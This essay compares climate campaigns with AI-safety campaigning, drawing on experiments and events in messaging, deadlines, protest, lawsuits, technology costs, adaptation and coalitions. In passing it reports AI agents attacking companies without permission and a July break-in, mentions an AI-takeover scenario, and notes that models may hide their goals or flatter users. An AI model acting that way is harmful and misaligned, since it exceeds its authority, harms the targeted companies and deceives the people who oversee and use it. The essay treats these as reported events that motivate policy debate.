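Campaigners have long worried that frightening people makes them stop listening. The best-known evidence comes from two small experiments that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published in 2011. In one, 97 students in Berkeley read a news article on global warming that ended with either devastation or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is fair became more sceptical after the bleak ending, while the hopeful ending made students less sceptical. In the other, 45 people recruited online completed word puzzles that suggested the world was either fair or unfair, then watched alarming climate advertisements. Those given the fair-world puzzles ended up more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions. Feinberg and Willer reasoned that the suffering of innocent children from climate change contradicts the belief that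 people get what they deserve, and that some people protect this belief by doubting the science.

The explanation is plausible, but 142 people are too few to build a campaign on. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and a large international team published a much bigger test in 2024, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They assigned people at random to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group, and measured four outcomes:

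| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer in time and place | +2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | +2.6% |
| Willingness to share climate information | Frightening or upsetting facts | +12.1% |
| Planting trees by doing a tedious task | None | No increase; several interventions reduced it |

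For the last outcome, people searched screens full of numbers for particular combinations, and the researchers paid for a tree for each screen completed. This was the only outcome that required real effort, and nothing the researchers tried improved it. The effects on the other outcomes were small and came mostly from people who already accepted climate science. Frightening messages were by far the most effective at getting people to post something, which may explain why campaigners who judge a message by how widely it spreads keep choosing them.

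Hopeful messages also carry a risk, since Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found in 2016 that good news about falling emissions made people less motivated to reduce them. The messenger may matter more than the tone. In 2021 Matthew Goldberg and colleagues reported a field experiment in two competitive congressional districts, where a month of online videos designed to appeal to Republicans raised their acceptance of climate science by several percentage points. That is a useful gain from advertising, although the researchers measured beliefs and not votes.

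Few experiments have tested messages about AI. The largest, by Hoes and Gilardi, raised people's worry about catastrophe, but worry doesn't necessarily lead to action. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether urgency increases support for policy responses. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 Americans, telling some that experts expected human-level AI by 2026, others by 2030 and others by 2060, and giving a control group no forecast. The forecasts somewhat increased expectations of job losses but did little to change support for policies such as retraining or a basic income. The study was about jobs, not catastrophe, and people who read one paragraph in a survey may react differently from people who hear a warning for months.

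Americans changed their behaviour to protect the ozone layer without tested messages, because the change was easy and cost them nothing. Since most Americans already want AI regulated, a campaign that raises worry by another 2% would gain little. It would probably gain more by giving people something specific to support and finding Republicans to recommend it.

### Deadlines and thresholds

Climate campaigners also tried to create urgency with a number. In 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5 °C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Journalists and activists turned this into "twelve years to save the planet". People could then judge a government's plan by whether it reached net zero by about 2050. Britain wrote the 2050 date into law in 2019, and governments responsible for most of the world's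 emissions have since announced similar goals. It is hard to know how much the target contributed to these commitments, because solar power was becoming cheap in the same years.

In January 2025 the WMO announced that 2024 had been about 1.55 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century, making it the first calendar year above 1.5 °C. No new limit followed, and ten days later Trump ordered the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. Scientists correctly explained that one hot year does not break the Paris target, which refers to a long-term average. But that average is usually taken over 20 years, so scientists could confirm a breach only about a decade after it happened, which makes the threshold a poor warning. Officials now talk about exceeding 1.5 °C and coming back below it by 2100.

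Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues warned in 2019 that climate deadlines were dangerous. If the date passes and life goes on, some people conclude that the scientists raised a false alarm, and others that it is too late to act. People also come to remember a deadline for action as a predicted date of doomsday. In 2018 Greta Thunberg, then a 15-year-old activist, shared an article claiming that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. The article misreported a scientist's remarks, and it gave 2023 as the deadline for ending fossil fuel use, not the date of extinction. Critics still mocked her when that year came, and she deleted the post.

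People who warn about AI are more exposed to this problem because they often predict when dangerous systems will arrive. In 2016, Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years, but hospitals still need radiologists. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, called its 2025 scenario of an AI takeover *AI 2027*, although its members' central estimates were later than 2027. The deadline in Amodei's September warning about a swarm of AI agents falls between March and September 2027. If nothing happens by then, he can say better security prevented it. He might be right, but the public will find it hard to tell that from a false alarm.

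AI forecasts have at least been wrong in both directions, whereas a climate deadline can only be met or missed. For example, AI reached gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad years earlier than forecasters expected. But temperature measurements can show whether the planet has passed 1.5 °C of warming, and there is no agreed test for general AI. Some people will say it has arrived while others say it is decades away, so a forecast may never clearly come true.

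Campaigners can avoid the problem of dates by tying a warning to an ability. For example, the warning "Before AI can run a cyberattack on this scale without help, developers should have to show that they can contain it" applies equally in 2027 and 2035, and an evaluator can check whether the condition has been met. Such a warning is less gripping than a year on a book cover, but forecast dates had so little effect on people in Menon and Zhang's experiment that campaigners would not lose much by leaving them out.

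## Which climate campaign methods carry over to AI

Besides writing messages and setting deadlines, climate campaigners marched, blocked roads, sued governments, lobbied for clean energy subsidies and looked for allies outside the environmental movement. Where these methods worked, they depended on conditions that AI campaigners may not have.

### Protest

A large march shows politicians how many voters care about an issue, and a disruptive stunt draws attention to an issue people were ignoring. In *The Impacts of Climate Activism*, Laura Thomas-Walters and three colleagues reviewed 53 studies and found strong evidence that activism moves public opinion and news coverage in favour of climate action. They found moderate evidence that it affects votes and what politicians talk about, and only suggestive evidence that it changes environmental policy or emissions. Commons Library's summary for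 activists, also titled *The Impacts of Climate Activism*, concludes that climate activism "generally works", which is true only if changing opinion counts as working.

Britain's net-zero law shows how hard it is to attribute a law to a protest. In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion, a group that uses civil disobedience, blocked roads and a bridge in central London for more than a week. Parliament declared a climate emergency on 1 May and wrote the 2050 net-zero target into law in June. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* credits the group with getting Parliament to adopt the language of emergency. But the government had already asked its advisers about a net-zero target in October 2018, so the law might have passed without the protests.

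Campaigners who block roads often say that they make moderate groups look reasonable, which sociologists call a positive radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about an activist group whose tactics and aims were either moderate or radical. They then read about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. In the climate experiment, average support for the second group was 73.2 on a 100-point scale among people who had read about radical tactics and 69.3 among those who had read about moderate ones, a small difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the animal rights experiment, radical aims without radical tactics made little difference to support. Simpson and colleagues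 point out that reading about two groups in quick succession makes a contrast between them more likely.

Just Stop Oil provided a test outside the laboratory in November 2022, when its members spent a week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) used YouGov surveys from before and after the protest. An earlier write-up by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, reports that 1,415 people answered both surveys. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Greater awareness did not increase support for climate policies, and it may have reduced support among people who were already sceptical. Some of the gain for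 Friends of the Earth may have come from the UN's yearly climate conference, which took place during the same fortnight.

The largest experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no radical flank effect. It tested how 8,001 people in France reacted to a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport, or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and support for a more moderate group did not rise. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) found that people disliked obstruction, but that it did not significantly change their support for the activists' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a similar result from 178 Australian students and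 511 people in the UK. Disruption may help a moderate group slightly, but none of these studies shows that it increases support for a policy.

AI protest is much younger and smaller than climate protest. According to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), two people attended the first demonstration by PauseAI UK in 2023. The group wants the government to stop companies developing the next generation of AI. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people at a London march on 28 February 2026, which it called the largest protest yet specifically about AI. In September, after news of AI agents hacking companies and new warnings about extinction, tens of thousands signed up to the campaign within days. Far fewer came to a PauseAI rally on 21 November. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts attendance at around 1,000, while Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de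 yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported hundreds.

Climate protest once grew much faster than AI protest has. Greta Thunberg began her school strike alone in August 2018, and seven months later organizers counted over a million strikers worldwide. In June 2025, Social Change Lab's researchers listed what a movement needs to grow like that: shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a story to tell, money, and politicians open to change. They found that AI fell short on most of these. Since then, the July break-in has provided a triggering event, and data centres have given people a grievance. But AI still has no leader like Thunberg, and the best-known people warning about it are elderly scientists and the heads of the companies that build it.

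Protest may also be best at winning public support, which AI campaigners hardly need because most Americans already want more regulation of AI. Marches could help more by making AI a higher priority for voters, though most of the climate experiments did not measure that. A radical wing might not help moderate AI campaigners either. Social Change Lab suspects that this flank effect works best in large movements, where people can easily tell the factions apart. After the M25 protest, 92% of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and no AI campaign group is likely to be nearly as well known.

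### Whether to build a mass movement

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether to want a mass movement. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued against one in September 2025. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes his prediction that simplistic ideas would take over such a movement and "muddy the policy conversation" with misguided proposals. He also feared that the public would lump serious organizations in with protesters it regarded as crackpots.

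The experiments give little support to the fear that radical groups discredit moderate ones. In Simpson's, moderates benefited from the presence of radicals, and the French study reports only that they did not benefit. Violence may be an exception. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, who also worked on the Just Stop Oil study, told Transformer that it can bring down a whole movement. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist allegedly made a threat. The activist reportedly belonged to Stop AI, and both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

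Leicht's fear of bad proposals is harder to dismiss, because voters rejected data centres nearly everywhere in November without making any frontier model safer. Rogers replies that experts underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects. She may be right, but a movement that understands the danger can still focus on whatever is easiest to win.

The main argument for a movement is that governments can easily undo what experts achieve without one. Transformer credits insiders with President Biden's 2023 order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute, and the testing and transparency rules in the EU AI Act. Trump rescinded the order, and the EU has since moved to delay parts of its law.

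Climate campaigners had a similar experience with the Waxman-Markey bill, after several large environmental groups had spent years working out its main terms with big companies. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued in 2013 that they had organized too little support outside Washington, so senators could let the bill die without fearing their own voters. Others blame the recession and the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. Skocpol's explanation still suggests that a well-drafted bill and good contacts may not be enough.

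*Notes from the other existential risk*, an August 2026 essay by a writer who has spent most of their career on climate, also calls for a movement. It draws on the philosopher Roman Krznaric's theory that rapid change requires a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas that are ready to use. AI has had something like a crisis and has plenty of policy proposals, so the essay concludes that the movement is missing. It adds that campaigners can recruit people but cannot choose when a crisis happens.

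Leicht and his critics could each be right about a different stage. Experts can write an incident-reporting rule without mass public support, and California and New York have passed such rules. The industry is likely to fight a binding limit on capability much harder, and politicians would most need pressure from voters to pass one.

### Lawsuits

A lawsuit lets a few people with good lawyers put pressure on a government even when they have too few votes to threaten it at an election. In the best-known successful climate case, the Dutch foundation Urgenda and about 900 citizens sued the Netherlands in 2013. In 2015 a court ordered the state to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The state had been on course for a cut of 17% at most. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019. The government closed one coal power station early, restricted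 others, and narrowly met the target, helped by the pandemic and a mild winter.

The Netherlands argued that it produced only about half a percent of the world's emissions and could not stop climate change alone. The judges answered that every country is responsible for its own share. They could also take the 25% figure from IPCC findings that the Dutch government had accepted, so they did not have to decide for themselves how much was enough.

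In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, who had argued that heat waves put them at particular risk. The court required only that reasonable measures had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not proof that a stricter Swiss policy would have prevented it. It let Switzerland choose the measures, and within about two months both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

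The International Court of Justice went furthest on legal duty in July 2025, when it held that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. The UN General Assembly had requested the advisory opinion after a campaign started by law students in the Pacific. The duty includes regulating private companies and applies even to states outside the climate treaties. But the opinion is not binding, and a state seeking compensation would still have to show a sufficiently direct link between another state's conduct and its own losses.

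In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a past event, the July break-in. The same month, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from further developing the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings.

| Case | Proof of causation | Legal duty | Remedy |
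|---|---|---|---|
| Urgenda (2019) | A country answers for its share of emissions, however small | Human rights to life and to private and family life | A 25% cut by 2020, by means the government chose |
| Swiss older women (2024) | Measures had a real prospect of reducing harm | Human right to private and family life | A finding of violation; Switzerland chooses the measures |
| International Court of Justice (2025) | Compensation needs a sufficiently direct link | Treaties and a general duty to prevent significant harm | None directly; the opinion is advisory |
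| California v. OpenAI (pending) | One developer and one attack | To have adequate safeguards, according to California | Undecided |
| Public Citizen and others v. five companies (pending) | The catastrophe lies in the future | To avoid unfair business practices | A halt to the most advanced development, if they win |

Causation is easier to prove for an AI incident than for a flood, because investigators have already described what OpenAI's agents did and whom they attacked. The Public Citizen suit is harder to prove, because it asks a judge to prevent a catastrophe and experts disagree about whether one is likely. In California, private plaintiffs who sue over unfair practices must also show that they have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court eased this test in 2023 by holding that an organization can count staff time diverted to oppose the practice as such a loss.

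AI companies' public warnings give plaintiffs an advantage that climate plaintiffs lacked, since Exxon kept its best forecasts largely out of public view. But if judges treat a warning as an admission, company lawyers will advise executives to stop giving them, and the public will learn less about the risks.

The remedy may be the Public Citizen suit's weakest point. In 2015, 21 young Americans sued their government for promoting fossil fuels. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that government policy might well have contributed to their injuries, but ruled that ordering a plan to phase out fossil fuels was beyond a court's power. A judge asked to halt advanced AI would face similar choices about which models count as the most advanced and when companies may start again, and would have no accepted figure like Urgenda's 25% to copy.

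The ozone case offers a better model. The lawsuit that forced the Environmental Protection Agency to set a date for deciding on CFCs rested on the Clean Air Act, which since 1977 had required the agency to act against substances likely to damage the ozone layer and endanger people. The plaintiffs only had to hold the agency to an existing duty. No federal law contains such a duty for AI, and only the state attorneys general can enforce the safety rules in California's and New York's AI laws. Campaigners might therefore achieve more by pushing for deadlines and a citizens' right to sue in the next AI law than by asking judges to halt AI under older laws.

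### Making the safe choice cheap

Cheap technology has probably slowed emissions more than any march or court ruling. Economists describe the fall in the price of solar panels with a learning curve:

C(x) = C₁ × x^(−b)

Here x is the total quantity ever produced, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage saved with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). For solar panels the learning rate has been about 20%, which makes b about 0.32. The world had roughly 1 gigawatt of solar power in 2000 and 1,000 gigawatts in 2022, or about ten doublings. Ten reductions of 20% leave 0.8^10, or 11%, of the original cost, so a panel that cost $5 would end up at about 54 cents, and actual prices fell even further.

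Solar power needed early buyers while panels were still expensive. From 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the market price of electricity. German customers paid for this through their bills, and the orders helped Chinese manufacturers expand and cut costs. Low prices then won over people who cared little about the climate. In 2025 the Texas Senate passed three bills to hold back wind and solar power, but all three died in the House after business groups opposed them. Low prices weakened the opposition but did not end it, and Congress cut the federal tax credits that same year.

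Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, doubted in 2023 that AI could follow the path of solar power, because safe AI systems are unlikely to become economically superior to unsafe ones. A solar panel provides the same electricity as a coal plant, but an AI system that asks permission more often or refuses more tasks is less useful to its owner. He thought limits on nuclear weapons might be a better model for AI.

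Part of the history of AI contradicts him. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer, came partly out of safety research. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The technique helped make ChatGPT a success. Companies will pay for safety that customers can notice, such as an assistant that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files.

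But customers can't see whether a model hides its goals, and they may prefer a flattering answer to an honest one. Newman's doubt holds for dangers like these. The technique also made AI more profitable, which probably sped up the race. Solar power displaces coal, whereas a safety technique that improves the product helps developers sell more of the technology that campaigners want to slow down.

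Safety techniques can be useful without becoming more profitable, because governments can more easily require something cheap. Second Thoughts gives the example of watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated content, which a law can require only if a reliable kind exists. Newman expected the direct cost of AI safety to be trivial compared with the trillions needed to rebuild the world's energy system. A footnote excludes the value of the products that a slowdown would postpone, which may be the largest cost. *Notes from the other existential risk* observes that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, as some people claim AI will.

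A rule can also come before the technology needed to meet it. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90% within about six years, although no carmaker knew how. By the 1975 model year, most new American cars had catalytic converters. They save drivers no money, but cars still have them because the law requires it. DuPont likewise resumed work on CFC substitutes when it expected regulation.

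This approach would suit AI safety better than waiting for a market, provided an inspector could check the result. Car exhaust is easy to measure, but there is no accepted test for whether an AI system would stay under control. Progress on safety also may not accumulate as it does in solar manufacturing, because each generation of models can behave in ways that earlier techniques don't handle. A government could now regulate AI security, containment and incident reporting the way it regulated car exhaust, but it could not yet do the same for an AI system's goals.

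### Preparing for harm as well as preventing it

Climate campaigners long avoided talking about adaptation, such as building sea walls or preparing hospitals for heat waves. Many thought it amounted to surrender and would give governments an excuse to keep burning carbon. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes Al Gore calling faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness" in 1992, though he had changed his mind by 2008. The ozone debate shows why campaigners worried. Reagan's interior secretary reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses, which would have been adaptation in place of a treaty.

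The fear that discussing adaptation would weaken support for cutting emissions seems exaggerated. In 2015 Amanda Carrico and colleagues found little sign that learning about adaptation reduced Americans' support. Neglecting adaptation also left developing countries short of money for it. UNEP estimated in 2025 that they would need more than $300 billion a year by 2035, and that they had received about $26 billion from foreign governments and development banks in 2023.

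Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued for adapting to AI in a 2024 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which the essay also quotes. Prevention works while only a few developers can build a dangerous system, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, so more developers will get there, and some will ignore the rules. Restrictions also block useful applications. Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend that society get better at avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against them and repairing the damage.

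In practice, adaptation means using the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it spreads. If a frontier model can find flaws in the software of power stations, their operators have perhaps a year to repair that software before a free model can find the same flaws. A legal limit on frontier models would lengthen that period, so prevention and adaptation support each other. The argument also holds whichever forecast of AI progress proves right, and *Notes from the other existential risk* proposes that test for deciding what to do first.

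Preparing for job losses is adaptation too. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* recommends wage insurance, wider public health coverage, training for growing industries, and perhaps a basic income. It also proposes taxing AI companies and saving part of the money in a permanent fund, as Alaska and Norway do with oil revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI have called for such a fund. The fund could help people who lose their jobs. But campaigners should consider that a yearly dividend for every resident, like the one Alaska pays from its fund, would give every voter a reason to want AI companies to grow.

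Adaptation requires that society survive the initial harm and have time to improve its defences. Both conditions hold for fraud, cyberattacks and unemployment caused by AI, and partly hold for engineered diseases, where early detection and stocks of protective equipment would save lives. They don't hold for an AI takeover, because nobody could learn from it afterwards. Companies may also prefer adaptation because other people do most of the work, so campaigners have reason to support it alongside limits on AI, but not as a substitute for them.

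### Allies with other goals

Climate groups won some of their clearest victories alongside people who did not share their main concern. The Keystone XL pipeline would have carried Canadian oil across Nebraska. Ranchers opposed it to protect their land, Native American nations to protect their water and treaty rights, and climate groups to keep the oil in the ground. Their different reasons hardly mattered because they all wanted the same decision. After more than a decade of dispute, President Biden revoked the pipeline's permit in 2021. The victory did less for the climate than for the ranchers, because oil companies found other routes and American oil production later set records.

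Opponents of data centres could give AI safety campaigners a similar victory with a similar weakness. Resources cites an estimate that local opposition has stopped or delayed $156 billion of data centre investment in the United States. It attributes most such opposition to people who want a say in what gets built near them and a share of the benefits. It advises developers to hire locally, avoid large tax breaks and support local institutions, and points to a large solar project in Indiana that overcame strong opposition and now pays millions of dollars in property taxes and rent.

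If developers take this advice, the alliance could dissolve without any gain in safety. A company that pays for a new school and builds its own wind farm will have answered most objections from residents and climate groups, and can then train whatever model it likes. PauseAI US addresses this by welcoming people with any worry about AI as long as they support its solutions, its organizing director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer. As in the Keystone campaign, supporters share a goal but can have different motives. However, this rule would exclude many of the people who voted against data centres.

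The London marches show how far apart campaigners' goals are. At the one in February, Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told protesters that they had come with different concerns and had all concluded "slow down", according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Pull The Plug, one of the groups behind that march, organized another with Extinction Rebellion on 5 December, which drew hundreds of people. In its invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug complained of misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and asked for democratic control of AI, but did not mention extinction or loss of control. A government could satisfy many of those demands with rules on copyright and clean power while leaving the most dangerous research alone.

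The invitation also offered marchers a choice of climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs. This may help turnout in London, but Heninger, in his history of American environmentalism, advises campaigners who want support from both parties to avoid such alliances. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, has a different objection. He told Transformer that safety campaigners and general opponents of AI disagree about basic facts, such as how much water data centres use.

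*Notes from the other existential risk* makes the best case for campaigning on widely shared worries about AI, despite the risk that the resulting rules won't help against catastrophe. In an Anthropic survey, 64% of people named job losses as a worry and only 27% named rogue AI, which came last. At a UN meeting on AI governance, the loudest applause the author heard was for a call to act on AI's effects on children. A movement that talks only about AI takeover will leave out most worried people. Campaigners could start from jobs or children and still ask for a rule that also helps against catastrophe, such as independent testing before release. Climate groups did this when they campaigned against coal power because of asthma, since closing a plant ended both its soot and its carbon emissions. But a ban on chatbots for children would protect children without slowing the next frontier model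 at all.

### Patience against urgency

People who know both fields agree that AI campaigners should learn from climate campaigns, but they disagree about how much time AI campaigners have. In 2023, Newman advised a long effort because he expected the next few years to bring disruption that society already knew how to handle, and the serious risks to come later. He thought campaigners could therefore start with small victories and shift opinion gradually, and that asking for too much too soon would make people reject the idea as outlandish.

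In *Governing the Unprecedented* (2026), Josephine Schwab, who works on climate governance, argues from the same climate history that waiting until harm is undeniable means acting too late. She sees a close parallel to AI in solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Start-ups are already raising money for it, and a few of them could change the climate for everyone before any rules exist. Since investors have already put hundreds of billions into AI, she considers licences before release and international coordination overdue. She also cites how quickly governments agreed on the ozone treaty. This example supports her case even better than she suggests, because governments acted before scientists agreed on what caused the ozone hole.

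Both writers want to build organizations and alliances now. Newman endorsed an argument for the six-month pause proposed in 2023: companies and governments need practice coordinating and have to start while it still seems too early. The two disagree only about whether to ask for strict limits before most people think such limits are reasonable.

If Schwab is wrong, campaigners may lose credibility and saddle developers with some unnecessary rules, which a later government can repeal. If Newman is wrong, the limits may come too late to matter. That difference favours urgency about limits, especially since AI agents have already attacked a company without anyone's permission, but some campaign methods are slow. Urgenda took six years to get a final judgment. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, but Transformer points out that it took 20 years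 to win its first major law. *Notes from the other existential risk* says AI campaigners have less time to learn, yet it urges them not to write off China by pointing to Beijing's change of course on climate, which took well over a decade.

To save time, Schwab would take AI proposals through the channels climate groups already have rather than build new ones. Climate groups have spent decades earning the trust of legislators, and she calls them natural allies on AI. Using their channels could save years in Brussels or London, but in Washington their closest allies are almost all Democrats, so AI campaigners who borrowed their contacts would also inherit their opponents. Schwab also wants any AI treaty to make leaving it expensive, as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade rules.
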